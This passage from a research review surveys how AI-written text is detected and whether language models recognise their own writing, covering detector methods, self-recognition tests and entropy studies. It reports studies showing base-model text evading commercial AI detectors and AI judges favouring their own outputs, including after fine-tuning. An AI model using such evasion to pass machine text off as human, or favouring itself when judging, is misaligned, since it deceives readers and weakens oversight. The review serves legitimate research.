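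It does better on post-trained models, whose text tends to use likely tokens. Bao and colleagues detected about 80% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text.

### Comparing a tuned model with its base

Subject matter is a problem for any detector that relies on how predictable a text is, because a simple sentence by a person can be more predictable than a technical paragraph by a machine. Wu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the text's probability under a post-trained model with its probability under the base model. A difficult topic lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels out.

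Their detector, LAPD, multiplies the difference in log-probability at each token by the token's surprisal under the tuned model. Suppose the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.3. The difference is 0.69, the surprisal is 0.51, and the token adds 0.35 to the score. A token with a probability of 0.01 under the tuned model and 0.05 under the base model adds −7.4. Words that post-training made rare therefore count strongly as evidence of a human author. LAPD then subtracts the average for alternative tokens and divides by their standard deviation, as Fast-DetectGPT does, but it draws the alternatives from the base model.

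Comparing the two models accounts for most of the improvement. On news stories, log-probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.70 under either model, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities gave 0.97, and the full LAPD method gave 0.99. Across four larger benchmarks, LAPD averaged 0.92 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.82. But on one of them, the difference alone scored 0.70, below Fast-DetectGPT's 0.81, and LAPD needed its other steps to reach 0.88.

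Wu and colleagues used a pair of Llama 2 models from 2023 to read the text, yet their method worked on news stories, fiction and scientific abstracts written by GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Post-training at different companies must therefore change text in partly similar ways. This similarity helps distinguish chat models' text from human text, but a model that relied on it would have difficulty telling its own text from another chat model's.

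### Base models that pass for human

If so much of the trace comes from post-training, text from base models should be hard to detect. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* with GPTZero and Pangram, commercial detectors that schools use to check students' work. They took the first sentences of 256 human-written and 256 machine-written passages and had base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B continue them. They ran the detectors on only the continuations.

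When the Llama base model continued human-written openings, GPTZero gave its text an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the chat version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gap was similar for Qwen and for machine-written openings, though human openings made the continuations look slightly more human.

Both versions write by sampling one token at a time, so the detectors can't be responding mainly to sampling. Xu and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained the chat models some more on ordinary educational web pages, using only next-token prediction. The detectors' scores moved much of the way back towards human, even though the models had still written all of the text.

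Base models may leave traces that current detectors miss. GPTZero and Pangram are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. If most of the machine text came from chat models, the classifiers had little chance to learn what base models do differently. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged 14 of 30 continuations by the base version of Qwen3-8B, but only 3 by a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and 1 by an OLMo model with 32 billion. These texts were at most 320 tokens long, which leaves little room for drift.

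Other measurements show the trace directly. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four base models had produced a text 87.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models that matched the same human source would produce indistinguishable texts, so at least three of the four must differ from any one human source, although each could be closer to the particular mixture of text it trained on. The reversed scores on unadjusted samples and the rising entropy that Cao and colleagues measured are further evidence. Sampling from an imperfect model therefore leaves a trace, but it differs from the one that commercial detectors pick up.

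Xu and colleagues leave open whether better post-training methods could avoid leaving a trace. Kempton and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of it is avoidable, since the overuse of likely tokens depended on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect a deeper trade-off, because an assistant that has to carry out a plan needs to be able to predict its own output. They also found that their RLHF models still predicted human text worse than base models after both had trained on more of it. Both groups could be right about different parts of the trace. A developer could remove stock phrases and excess confidence, but an assistant that reliably answers questions will still not write like a random web page.

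### When detection fails but the trace remains

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared tweets from ordinary chat models with tweets from versions fine-tuned on real tweets. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets were longer than human tweets and had far more emojis. Fine-tuning nearly removed both differences. On GPT-4o's tweets, the accuracy of the detector GPTZero fell from 94.5% before fine-tuning to 49.4% after, no better than guessing, and people's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

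But a classifier trained on examples from the same fine-tuned model still got 71.6% right, down from 99.9%. Even a single tweet contained evidence of authorship that GPTZero missed. Tweets are also about the hardest case because they are so short.

Detection also depended on which model scored the text. Dawkins and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on tweets from four fine-tuned Llama models. When the model that had written the tweets scored them, AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.82. When the scorer was a model fine-tuned from the same chat model on a different amount of the same data, they were between 0.64 and 0.74. A model's own probabilities can thus be more useful for detecting its text than those of a closely related model. But for tweets from the ordinary chat version of Llama-3-8B, scoring with the much older GPT-2 worked better than scoring with the model itself, with AUROCs of 0.86 and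 0.75 respectively.

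## Can a model say whether it wrote a text?

A model may be unable to say whether it wrote a text even when the text contains plenty of evidence about its author. Researchers test explicit recognition by showing a model a text and asking whether the model wrote it, and they have reached opposite conclusions. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. A year later, Bai and colleagues reported that ten newer models consistently failed to recognise their own writing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers asked the question, which other texts they used and how they scored the answers.

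### Choosing between two texts

Panickssery and colleagues took 2,000 news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries. Three chat models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2) summarized the same articles. Each model then read an article with two summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model, and had to answer "1" or "2" to identify its own. Guessing would be right half the time.

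Models often favour an option because of its position. GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the two summaries was swapped in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. The researchers therefore asked every question twice, once in each order, and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary.

GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail to having written its own summaries. The averages were 0.54 and 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.51 on both datasets for Llama 2, so only GPT-4 showed a clear ability to recognize its own text. For all three models, human summaries were the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models. GPT-4 ruled out Llama 2's summaries no more easily than GPT-3.5's, although one would expect the less similar model's summaries to be easier.

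The result also depends on the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with pairs of ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-4 scored below 50% and did worse than GPT-3.5.

### Picking the best answer

A model could do well on a paired test without recognizing its own writing. If it writes better than the models it is compared with, it only has to pick the better text.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found signs of this. They adapted the security questions that banks use to check a customer's identity, and had ten models write questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves. One question asked for three attributes of any entity the answering model chose to imagine, and another asked for a count of the letter "e" in a sentence. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers discarded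 answers that named a model or a company. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five.

Several models scored well below chance. Given two short answers with no telltale openings or refusals, Cohere's Command R+ picked its own 37% of the time and GPT-3.5 41%. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score 50%, so these two must have detected a difference but usually picked the wrong answer. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers, while stronger models tended to pick their own. The pattern was much the same when models were asked which answer they preferred.

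Davidson and colleagues suggest that preference training could cause this. It pushes a model towards answers that score well, so the model may come to treat any high-scoring answer as something it would have written. They had no objective measure of answer quality to test this conjecture with.

Two models did better than this account predicts. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user or saying how exciting the prompt was, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. On short answers that opened with a preamble, Llama chose its own 80% of the time and Claude 82%. Without preambles or refusals, they still chose their own 67% and 62% of the time. Both were among the strongest models in the group, so quality may explain part of this remaining accuracy.

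The percentages also depend on the number of options. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a randomly varying score and adds a fixed bonus, X, to its own. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the chance of choosing correctly between two answers is

accuracy = Φ(X/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 67% implies a bonus of about 0.62. With five answers, the same bonus gives an accuracy of only about 37%, where guessing gives 20%.

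### Taking quality out

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to separate recognition from quality. The researchers tested 21 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on summaries, open-ended conversation, safety questions and code. They used ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of models' answers, as a stand-in for quality.

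In paired tests, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which its rating exceeded the other writer's. The fitted line gives an average accuracy of 60% against an equally rated writer and about 45%, which is below chance, against a writer rated 100 points higher. A similar test that includes both strong and weak models can therefore make one model seem able to recognize its own writing and another seem unable to, even if both are equally good at recognizing their own style.

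But the rating gap explained only about a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy for a given model and type of task. The table shows some models' fitted accuracy against an equally rated writer, in the paired test and in a single-text test. Chance is 50% in both.

| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
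| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest example of how differences in text quality can hide a model's ability to recognize its own writing. It was the lowest-rated model in the comparison, and its unadjusted accuracy was significantly below chance on several kinds of task because it repeatedly claimed better models' text as its own. However, the adjustment assumes that a rating gap biases every model's judgments equally, and a leaderboard rating is a crude measure of the quality of a particular answer. When St. Amand and colleagues kept only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, some models stayed above chance, but too few pairs remained for a firm conclusion.

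The newest models in the comparison date from 2025. Higher-rated models did better overall, so today's models might score higher. But part of that advantage comes from being compared with weaker models, and that part would disappear if the models were equally strong.

### Length and other giveaways

St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for length, which can be a strong clue. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tried to remove such clues in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*. They studied two versions of one small model, the chat model and the base model it was built from.

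Three of their four collections used summaries or answers drawn from news and Wikipedia articles. The fourth used a harder task from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. A model reads the beginning of a human text, such as a Reddit post or part of the EU's AI Act, and writes a continuation. Later it has to tell its own continuation from the real one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes Laine and colleagues' results as mixed across models, but clearly above chance for some. *AwarenessBench* has since tested 18 models on a version of the task. It sets the human score at 100% because people made no mistakes in a pilot.

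In paired tests, the Llama chat model could tell its own text from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in every collection except the continuations. But its texts were usually longer, and its answers tended to correlate with length, so Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length and reran the tests. The model then mostly lost its ability to tell its text from other chat models' text, but it was still right about 66% to 73% of the time when the other text was human.

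On the Wikipedia questions, trimming made the model more accurate at telling its own answers from human ones. The human answers were longer there, so the model's tendency to label long texts as its own had been causing errors.

The base model failed. On the news summaries it did even worse with untrimmed texts than with trimmed ones, partly because its own texts were longer and it attributed longer texts to somebody else. It had apparently detected a difference between the texts but misjudged what it meant. The chat model may therefore have used length because it had learned something true about its own answers. If so, trimming removes some real self-knowledge along with the shortcut.

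Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned to recognise its writing from exposure to its own outputs during post-training. That would explain why the base model failed, and it fits the argument in the section on theory that pretraining contains no examples of a model's own text. The failure isn't conclusive evidence, because base models are also worse at following instructions. But the base model consistently misused length as a cue, which suggests that it did respond to the question.

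The chat model also seems not to have used the most obvious statistical evidence, which is how predictable each text was to it. Its own texts were much more predictable to it than human ones in all four collections, yet its choices correlated only weakly and inconsistently with predictability (0.16 or less). In most comparisons, it would have been right more often if it had always picked the more predictable text as its own. So the excess-surprisal test and related tests show what a model could compute, but this model apparently answered on some other basis when asked directly.

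The model's explanations didn't reveal the basis for its judgments. It hadn't written either of two summaries, but it rejected one on the grounds that it was a straightforward account of the article, and claimed the other as its own for much the same reason.

### One text, yes or no

Judging a single text is harder because the model has nothing to compare it with. It also introduces a new problem because many models are strongly biased toward answering "yes" or toward answering "no", regardless of the text.

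In Panickssery and colleagues' version, Llama 2 gave an average probability above 0.7 that it had written a summary, whoever the author was, and GPT-3.5's average was at least as high. GPT-4's average was below 0.2 for every source, including itself. To correct for these biases, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave for different summaries of the same article. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.04 for its own summary and 0.01 for a human one, it answers no both times, but its score of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8, counts as recognition.

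Ackerman and Panickssery used a similar rule, counting a success whenever "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the other text. In comparisons with human text, the Llama chat model succeeded 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% of the time on the four collections. The 52%, on the Wikipedia questions, was within the range of chance. The base model scored between 48% and 51% on all four.

Bai and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. They then asked every model whether it had written each text. Each model had written only one text in ten, so it could score 90% by always answering no, and the researchers used this as their baseline. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

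Falling short of 90% doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its writing, as some invented response habits show.

| Response habit | Accuracy if 10% of texts are its own | Accuracy if 50% are its own |
|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 90% | 50% |
| Says yes to 60% of all texts | 42% | 50% |
| Says yes to 60% of its own texts and 20% of others | 78% | 70% |

The model in the last row has some real ability to recognize its own texts, but when those texts are rare, it scores lower than it would by always answering "no". St. Amand and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a model's own texts and all other texts equal total weight, as in the last column.

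Bai and colleagues' other measurements are stronger evidence that the models failed. They calculated F1, which combines the share of a model's claims that were correct with the share of its own texts that it claimed. The hypothetical model in the last row of the table would have an F1 of about 35%. None of the ten real models reached 30%, and those that came closest did so largely by claiming a great many texts. A model that rarely claims a text could still have a weak ability to recognize its own writing, but no model showed signs of a strong one.

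The recorded answers depended heavily on each model's habits. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM claimed to have written nearly half of them. GPT-5's stated reason was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly denied writing the short texts and claimed to have written the long ones.

The same models did no better at choosing an author from a list of all ten. Only four or five ever named themselves, depending on the length of the texts, and GPT-4.1 named itself every time. In one case GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5, reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. A model's training data may contain less about it than about its predecessors, because most of what people write about a model appears after that data ends. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, since most of the models could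 identify the major model families by name. Their reasoning often ranked GPT and Claude highest and attributed good writing to them, much as the models in Davidson and colleagues' study had picked the best answer.

Bai and colleagues also compared each model only with other models, which is harder than comparing it with humans. The single texts, machine-written alternatives and 90% baseline all made success less likely than in Panickssery and colleagues' paired test. St. Amand and colleagues, who used equal weighting, also found most models close to chance on single texts. But Claude Opus 4.1 was highly accurate on three of the four kinds of task, and GPT-4.1 did well on all four.

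A model may register internally whether it wrote a text and still answer incorrectly. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three 8-billion-parameter models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Their average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. Yet each model's internal activity differed between its own texts and others. The researchers identified the patterns typical of each group, used them to classify new texts, and then altered the model's internal state so that its answer matched the classification. Accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%.

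Those figures measure the researchers' classifier, because it decided who the author was before the model answered. The experiment is evidence that the models' internal signals contained information about authorship, but it doesn't show that the models could have used it. As in other results, human text was easier to tell apart than another model's text. The classifier for Qwen3-8B was right 99.5% of the time against human text and 66% against Llama's. A later section covers what such internal signals do.

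Having something to compare with may also explain a more encouraging result. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six leading models write stories, edited part of each story with the same or another model, and asked the model that wrote the story which part had changed. Across 36,000 stories, the models consistently beat chance, though by margins that varied widely depending on which model wrote the story and which edited it. They did worse on longer stories and when the edit came near the beginning or the end. The rest of the story provides a sample of the writer's style, so a model could find the edit by looking for the part that doesn't fit. Another careful reader might do the same, so success doesn't require a model to have prior knowledge of its own writing.

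### Its own writing, or any machine's?

Models are best at picking out their own text when the alternative is human text, so they may be recognising machine writing in general. In an early round of their work, Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a person, and asking which came from an AI model. Claude beat chance on all four collections of texts. It did better than Llama itself on the continuations, about as well on the two sets of news summaries, and worse on the Wikipedia questions. General knowledge of machine writing was therefore enough to match most of Llama's apparent self-recognition.

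Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed a larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one-sentence news summaries from different sources, about 30 from each, and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones, so it distinguished the two very well. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model and by other chat models, so its answers could distinguish those from its own no better than guessing would.

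Predictability alone can't explain the model's answers. It answered that it had not written famous passages, such as those from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, even though it had memorised them and could predict them very well.

Asvin G. then had the same model write summaries in character, such as a librarian, a pirate or a dragon. When the model returned to its normal assistant role, it claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, though it had written both. When it answered in the same character that had written a summary, the average probability rose to 0.78. Its claims didn't depend only on whether the characters matched, since as a pirate it claimed the dragon's text 97% of the time, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's only 30% of the time. The model seems to recognise the sort of thing its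 current character would write, and that character is ordinarily an AI assistant much like any other company's.

This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's results with trimmed texts, where the smaller Llama could still tell its own writing from people's but not from other chat models'. It doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 scored well above chance in St. Amand and colleagues' tests, where all the alternatives came from other models. Some models can probably recognize something in their own style beyond what assistants have in common.

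Models have become much better at telling machine writing from human writing. In n8programs' test, accuracy rose from 52% with GPT-4 to over 90% by early 2026. GPT-4's own accuracy rose to 85% when the prompt included eight labelled examples, four by AI and four by people. It could evidently detect a difference between the two kinds of text but didn't know which kind was the machine's. The Llama base model that misread length had the same problem.

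n8programs concludes that older models had seen too little AI-written text in training, since ChatGPT and its successors had not yet filled the web with it. The examples could also have taught GPT-4 the quirks of this particular dataset, so the jump to 85% may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

To make the test harder, n8programs kept only passages that another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, had misjudged twice, 763 by people and 763 by AI. Without examples, GPT-5.5 classified 87% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 73%. With eight examples of each kind, they reached 96% and 94%. Even the best version, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, wrongly labeled 4.6% of the human passages as AI, which is too many for a teacher to rely on it when accusing a student.

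n8programs recommends using Pangram's product rather than asking a chat model. Pangram, a detection company, suggested this study and supplied the dataset and computing credits, but independent work supports the advice, at least for older and smaller models. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on human and machine answers matched for length. GPT-4o-mini, when simply asked, had an AUROC of 0.91 on explanations written for a general audience. Small classifiers reached at least 0.99 on the kind of text they had trained on, but did worse on text from other sources.

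### Teaching a model to recognise itself

Models that are poor at recognising their own writing can quickly learn to do so. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, labelled to show which summary it had written, and tested it on other articles. They also asked it which summary was better, to see whether its preference for its own work changed. The table gives the average probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to its own summary on each question.

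| Training | XSUM: "mine" | XSUM: "better" | CNN: "mine" | CNN: "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Finding the longer summary, on CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Recognition improved most on the collection used for training, but it also improved on the other. Llama 2 was less successful. According to the paper's summary, both models scored more than 90% after fine-tuning, but the detailed results for Llama 2 range from 45% to 79%.

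Models' preference for their own text rose together with their recognition of it, and Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the recognition causes the preference. Quality didn't seem to justify the preference, since human judges chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, much smaller margins than GPT-4 gave itself.

To check that fine-tuning in general wasn't responsible, the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as finding the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Recognition and preference still moved together, along the same line as before. The researchers read this as support for the link, but a model may simply have learned to pick one kind of summary and kept picking it when the wording of the question changed. Both questions show the model the same two summaries and ask for a "1" or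 a "2". The last row of the table is hard to explain otherwise, because that model was trained only on length, and both its scores on CNN/DailyMail fell below 0.2.

In a separate experiment, which involved no training, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, the average probability with which GPT-4 preferred its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with false ones, so being told that it had written a summary affected its judgement. On CNN/DailyMail, the figure fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, so something in the text must have mattered more than the label.

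St. Amand and colleagues repeated the training with three newer models and found that its effects carried over further. Models trained on pairs generally improved on single texts too, and training on one kind of task usually helped with others, though least reliably with code. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, and the Qwen model to claim text by a larger GPT-OSS model. This false recognition also carried over to new kinds of test, so fine-tuning can teach a model to treat another model's style as its own. When acting as a judge, each model then ranked the text it had learned to claim more highly.

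## Do models react to their own text without being asked?

A model could fail every test of explicit recognition and still treat its own writing differently. Users of base models described such reactions years before anyone measured them. Existing measurements cover how confident a model is about the next token, which is less striking than what users described.

### The claim about base models

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, claimed that larger models often become aware that they are generating text, when their training was to predict text that already existed. janus is a pseudonymous researcher who experimented a lot with base models, and offered this as personal experience. The proposed explanation was that generated text drifts away from the training text, so a model can tell the two apart. The post also argues, as Asvin G. and Lindsey later did, that pretraining gives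 a model no reason to consider the effects of its own output. If base models do notice that they are generating, they probably do it with their general skill at working out what kind of document they are in. (GPT-4 drafted most of the post, and janus selected and endorsed the text.)

*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, reacted to its own text. In fiction, the reaction usually followed a mistake. If a character in a Victorian story took out a cell phone, the model had to continue from there, and a dream or a simulation would explain the phone, so the characters started to discuss whether their world was real. At other times GPT-3 got stuck in a loop and then produced a sentence about language models. One passage degenerated into a column of "and"s, followed by a line about an essay on how to use GPT-2.

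GPT-3's training data included web pages about the older GPT-2's tendency to repeat itself, so a discussion of GPT-2 was a likely continuation after a loop. GPT-3 was reacting to a trace that generation left in the text, but this requires no self-knowledge. It would presumably have continued the same column of "and"s in the same way if a person had typed it.

In the comments on the 2023 post, Matt Goldenberg doubted that a model would make such remarks unless somebody steered it towards them, and asked for examples. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali had seen the same behaviour in a large model but wasn't allowed to share its output. He expected the behaviour to appear even if software picked the continuations at random, and Goldenberg agreed that this would settle the question. janus replied that a team in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was already working on measurements.

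Another commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* objected that pretraining penalises a model for claiming to be a language model, unless the training text contains such claims. This objection is weaker now that the web is full of chatbot output. The commenter also asked for an update on the measurements but got no answer in the thread, and no systematic count seems to have appeared since.

The available evidence is limited. *impressions from base gpt 4* reports that text written with the base version of GPT-4 soon began to describe itself. The writer used Loom, janus's program for generating several continuations at each step and choosing between them, and admits to often choosing this kind of text. *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms* describes a small test of the base version of Llama 3 8B with almost empty prompts, but stray output from the command-line program contaminated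 the runs. *Me, Myself, and AI*, the paper behind the Situational Awareness Dataset, included base models among the 16 it tested, but it used questions and instructions, so it couldn't measure how often models remark on their own text unprompted.

Choosing between continuations can make a rare event look common. Suppose that 0.5% of continuations contain some hint that a machine is writing, and that a user who likes such hints sees eight continuations at each step. Over 20 steps, the user has a 55% chance of seeing at least one hint. With a single random continuation at each step, the chance would be about 10%.

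Base models may also benefit more from noticing machine text than they did in 2023. *implications of predicting the next token*, an essay from 2026, points out that training data now contains a lot of text by GPT models. A model that recognizes such text can use its own inclinations as a shortcut to predicting it, because a similar model wrote it. That writer is always an earlier model, though, and the essay compares this to chasing an afterimage. So a model still sees none of its own text in pretraining, but it does see text by similar models, which might be enough to teach it something useful.

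### Confidence on own and foreign answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a reaction that a model could show without commenting on the text. They measured the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. The difference is large, but web pages also differ from chat answers in subject and style, and only the chat answers came with role markers.

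A better comparison used five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All five answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What causes earthquakes?" Llama then read every answer in three formats: in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and without any role markers. In all three, its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. Placing text in the assistant's turn also lowered entropy by itself.

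When each of the five models read every set of answers, it was most confident on its own, as mentioned in the first section. If Llama's answers had just been easier to predict than the others, all five models should have been most confident on Llama's. If chance determined which answers each model was most confident on, all five would match their own about once in 3,125 tries.

The gap grew with model size, from essentially nothing at around 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. A drop of that size is like removing 10% to 33% of the options from a choice between equally likely tokens. The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, with entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes". That can't describe this comparison at the smallest size, where there was hardly any difference.

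The growth with size is also less clear than it looks. The foreign answers always came from the same five large models, so the test compared the smallest models' answers with those of models more than ten times their size. A small model's answers are probably clumsier and therefore harder to predict, which could cancel out a real advantage on its own text. Each size class also contained only two or three models.

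### When the gap appears in training

OLMo-3 32B is useful because its developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model first learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then teaches it to favour the better of two answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and gets a reward when they pass an automatic check. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared each version's entropy on its own answers with its average entropy on the five large models' answers.

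| Version | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After SFT | Lower on own text | Higher on own text |
| After DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

The gap therefore appeared before the model trained on its own samples, which surprised Asvin G. and Lindsey. This finding also complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation for explicit recognition, that a chat model learns to recognise its writing from exposure to its own outputs. Training on other people's examples and preferences seems to be enough for implicit recognition.

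But each version of OLMo wrote its own answers, so the text changed at every stage along with the reader. The SFT version might have become better at reading its own style, or it might have started to write answers that are easier to predict in the assistant's turn. Having every version read every other version's answers would help separate these explanations. Looking for the same pattern in a second family of models would also be useful, since the order of the stages and the data in each are specific to OLMo.

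### One model in several characters

The pattern also held when a system message told all five models to act as a pirate or a scientist. Each model was still most confident on text it had written itself in that character.

Asvin G. and Lindsey then had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write as each of eight characters and read every text as each of the eight. Entropy was lowest when the writing and reading characters matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base model. The model's confidence depended on whether the text was what it would have written under its current instructions, which is close to this report's definition of own text. It can't have depended simply on whether the model was the author, since the same parameters produced every text.

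In a related experiment by G., Llama answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then read each answer under a plain assistant prompt. Over roughly the first 20 tokens, its average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original prompt, but by token 80 the difference had narrowed. The model had inferred the character from the earlier tokens, as any good predictor would. If foreign text lowers a model's confidence mainly because it is unexpected, the effect should fade in long texts, and an average over whole answers would hide the change.

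### A feedback loop

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that part of the gap comes from a feedback loop. An unsurprising token makes the model more confident about the next one, so it tends to produce another unsurprising token, which raises its confidence again.

They found signs of this even in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. As its text got longer, its entropy fell at a low temperature and rose at a high one. At temperature 1, its entropy stayed roughly level across 20 continuations of web text, whereas Cao and colleagues found a slow rise in the base models they tested.

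To measure the effect of a single token, the researchers took a fixed context and recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction. They added one token with surprisal S, which could be the model's top choice or something further down the list, and recorded the new entropy H′. Repeating this with 20 choices of token in many contexts gave a roughly linear relation:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

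On the right, S − H is the excess surprisal from the section on theory, here as a fraction of the entropy. The slope a measures how strongly the model reacts to it. The intercept β is the change in entropy after a token that was exactly as surprising as the model expected. With invented values of a = 0.2 and a starting entropy of 1 nat, the new entropy would be:

| Surprisal of the added token | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.1 |
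|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The measured slope was similar in a base model reading web pages, the chat model reading the same pages, and the chat model at the start of a chat answer. The intercept was near zero for both models on web pages but strongly negative in the chat.

The slope alone could produce a gap between own and foreign text. A model's own samples at temperature 1 have an average excess surprisal of zero, so their effects on entropy roughly cancel out. Foreign text tends to surprise an overconfident chat model more than it expects, and each such surprise pushes its entropy up. This might also explain why base models show no gap although they have the same slope, because a well-calibrated base model isn't systematically surprised by human text either. (The answers in the five-model comparison came from chat models, so the explanation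 may not carry over completely.)

The intercept is harder to interpret. In the chat condition, the researchers measured it only at the end of the prompt, where the added token is the first token of the answer. On web pages, they measured it while the model was reading a passage. The first token of an answer may settle a lot about how the answer will begin, so the drop in entropy could be specific to the start of an answer rather than general to chat. The model also hasn't written any of its answer at that point, so the negative intercept can't be a reaction to text it has already written. It is evidence that the assistant's turn makes the model more confident, regardless of who wrote the preceding text.

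The researchers also tested whether the model's internal record of surprise affects its confidence. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. They then steered the model by pushing its activations towards one of these averages in the first 40 of its 80 layers. Steering towards low surprise lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards high surprise raised it.

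The model's activations also encoded its own entropy, but steering along that encoding barely changed the entropy of the output. When the target varied over a range of 0.93 nats, the output's entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web pages. This makes it less likely that a push in just any meaningful direction would have changed the model's confidence, though the comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different layers and strengths.

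Steering therefore supports one link in the loop, from surprise to confidence. It doesn't show how much of the gap between the model's own text and foreign text comes from that link. To find out, researchers could block the surprise signal while the model reads both kinds of text and see whether the gap closes. Asvin G. and Lindsey claim only that the signal could account for part of the effect, and they don't know how the model turns surprise into confidence.

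### Recognition, or just familiar ground?

A model could produce most of these results without recognising its own text. Models tend to write their way into contexts where they can predict the next words confidently, so their own text would contain many such contexts.

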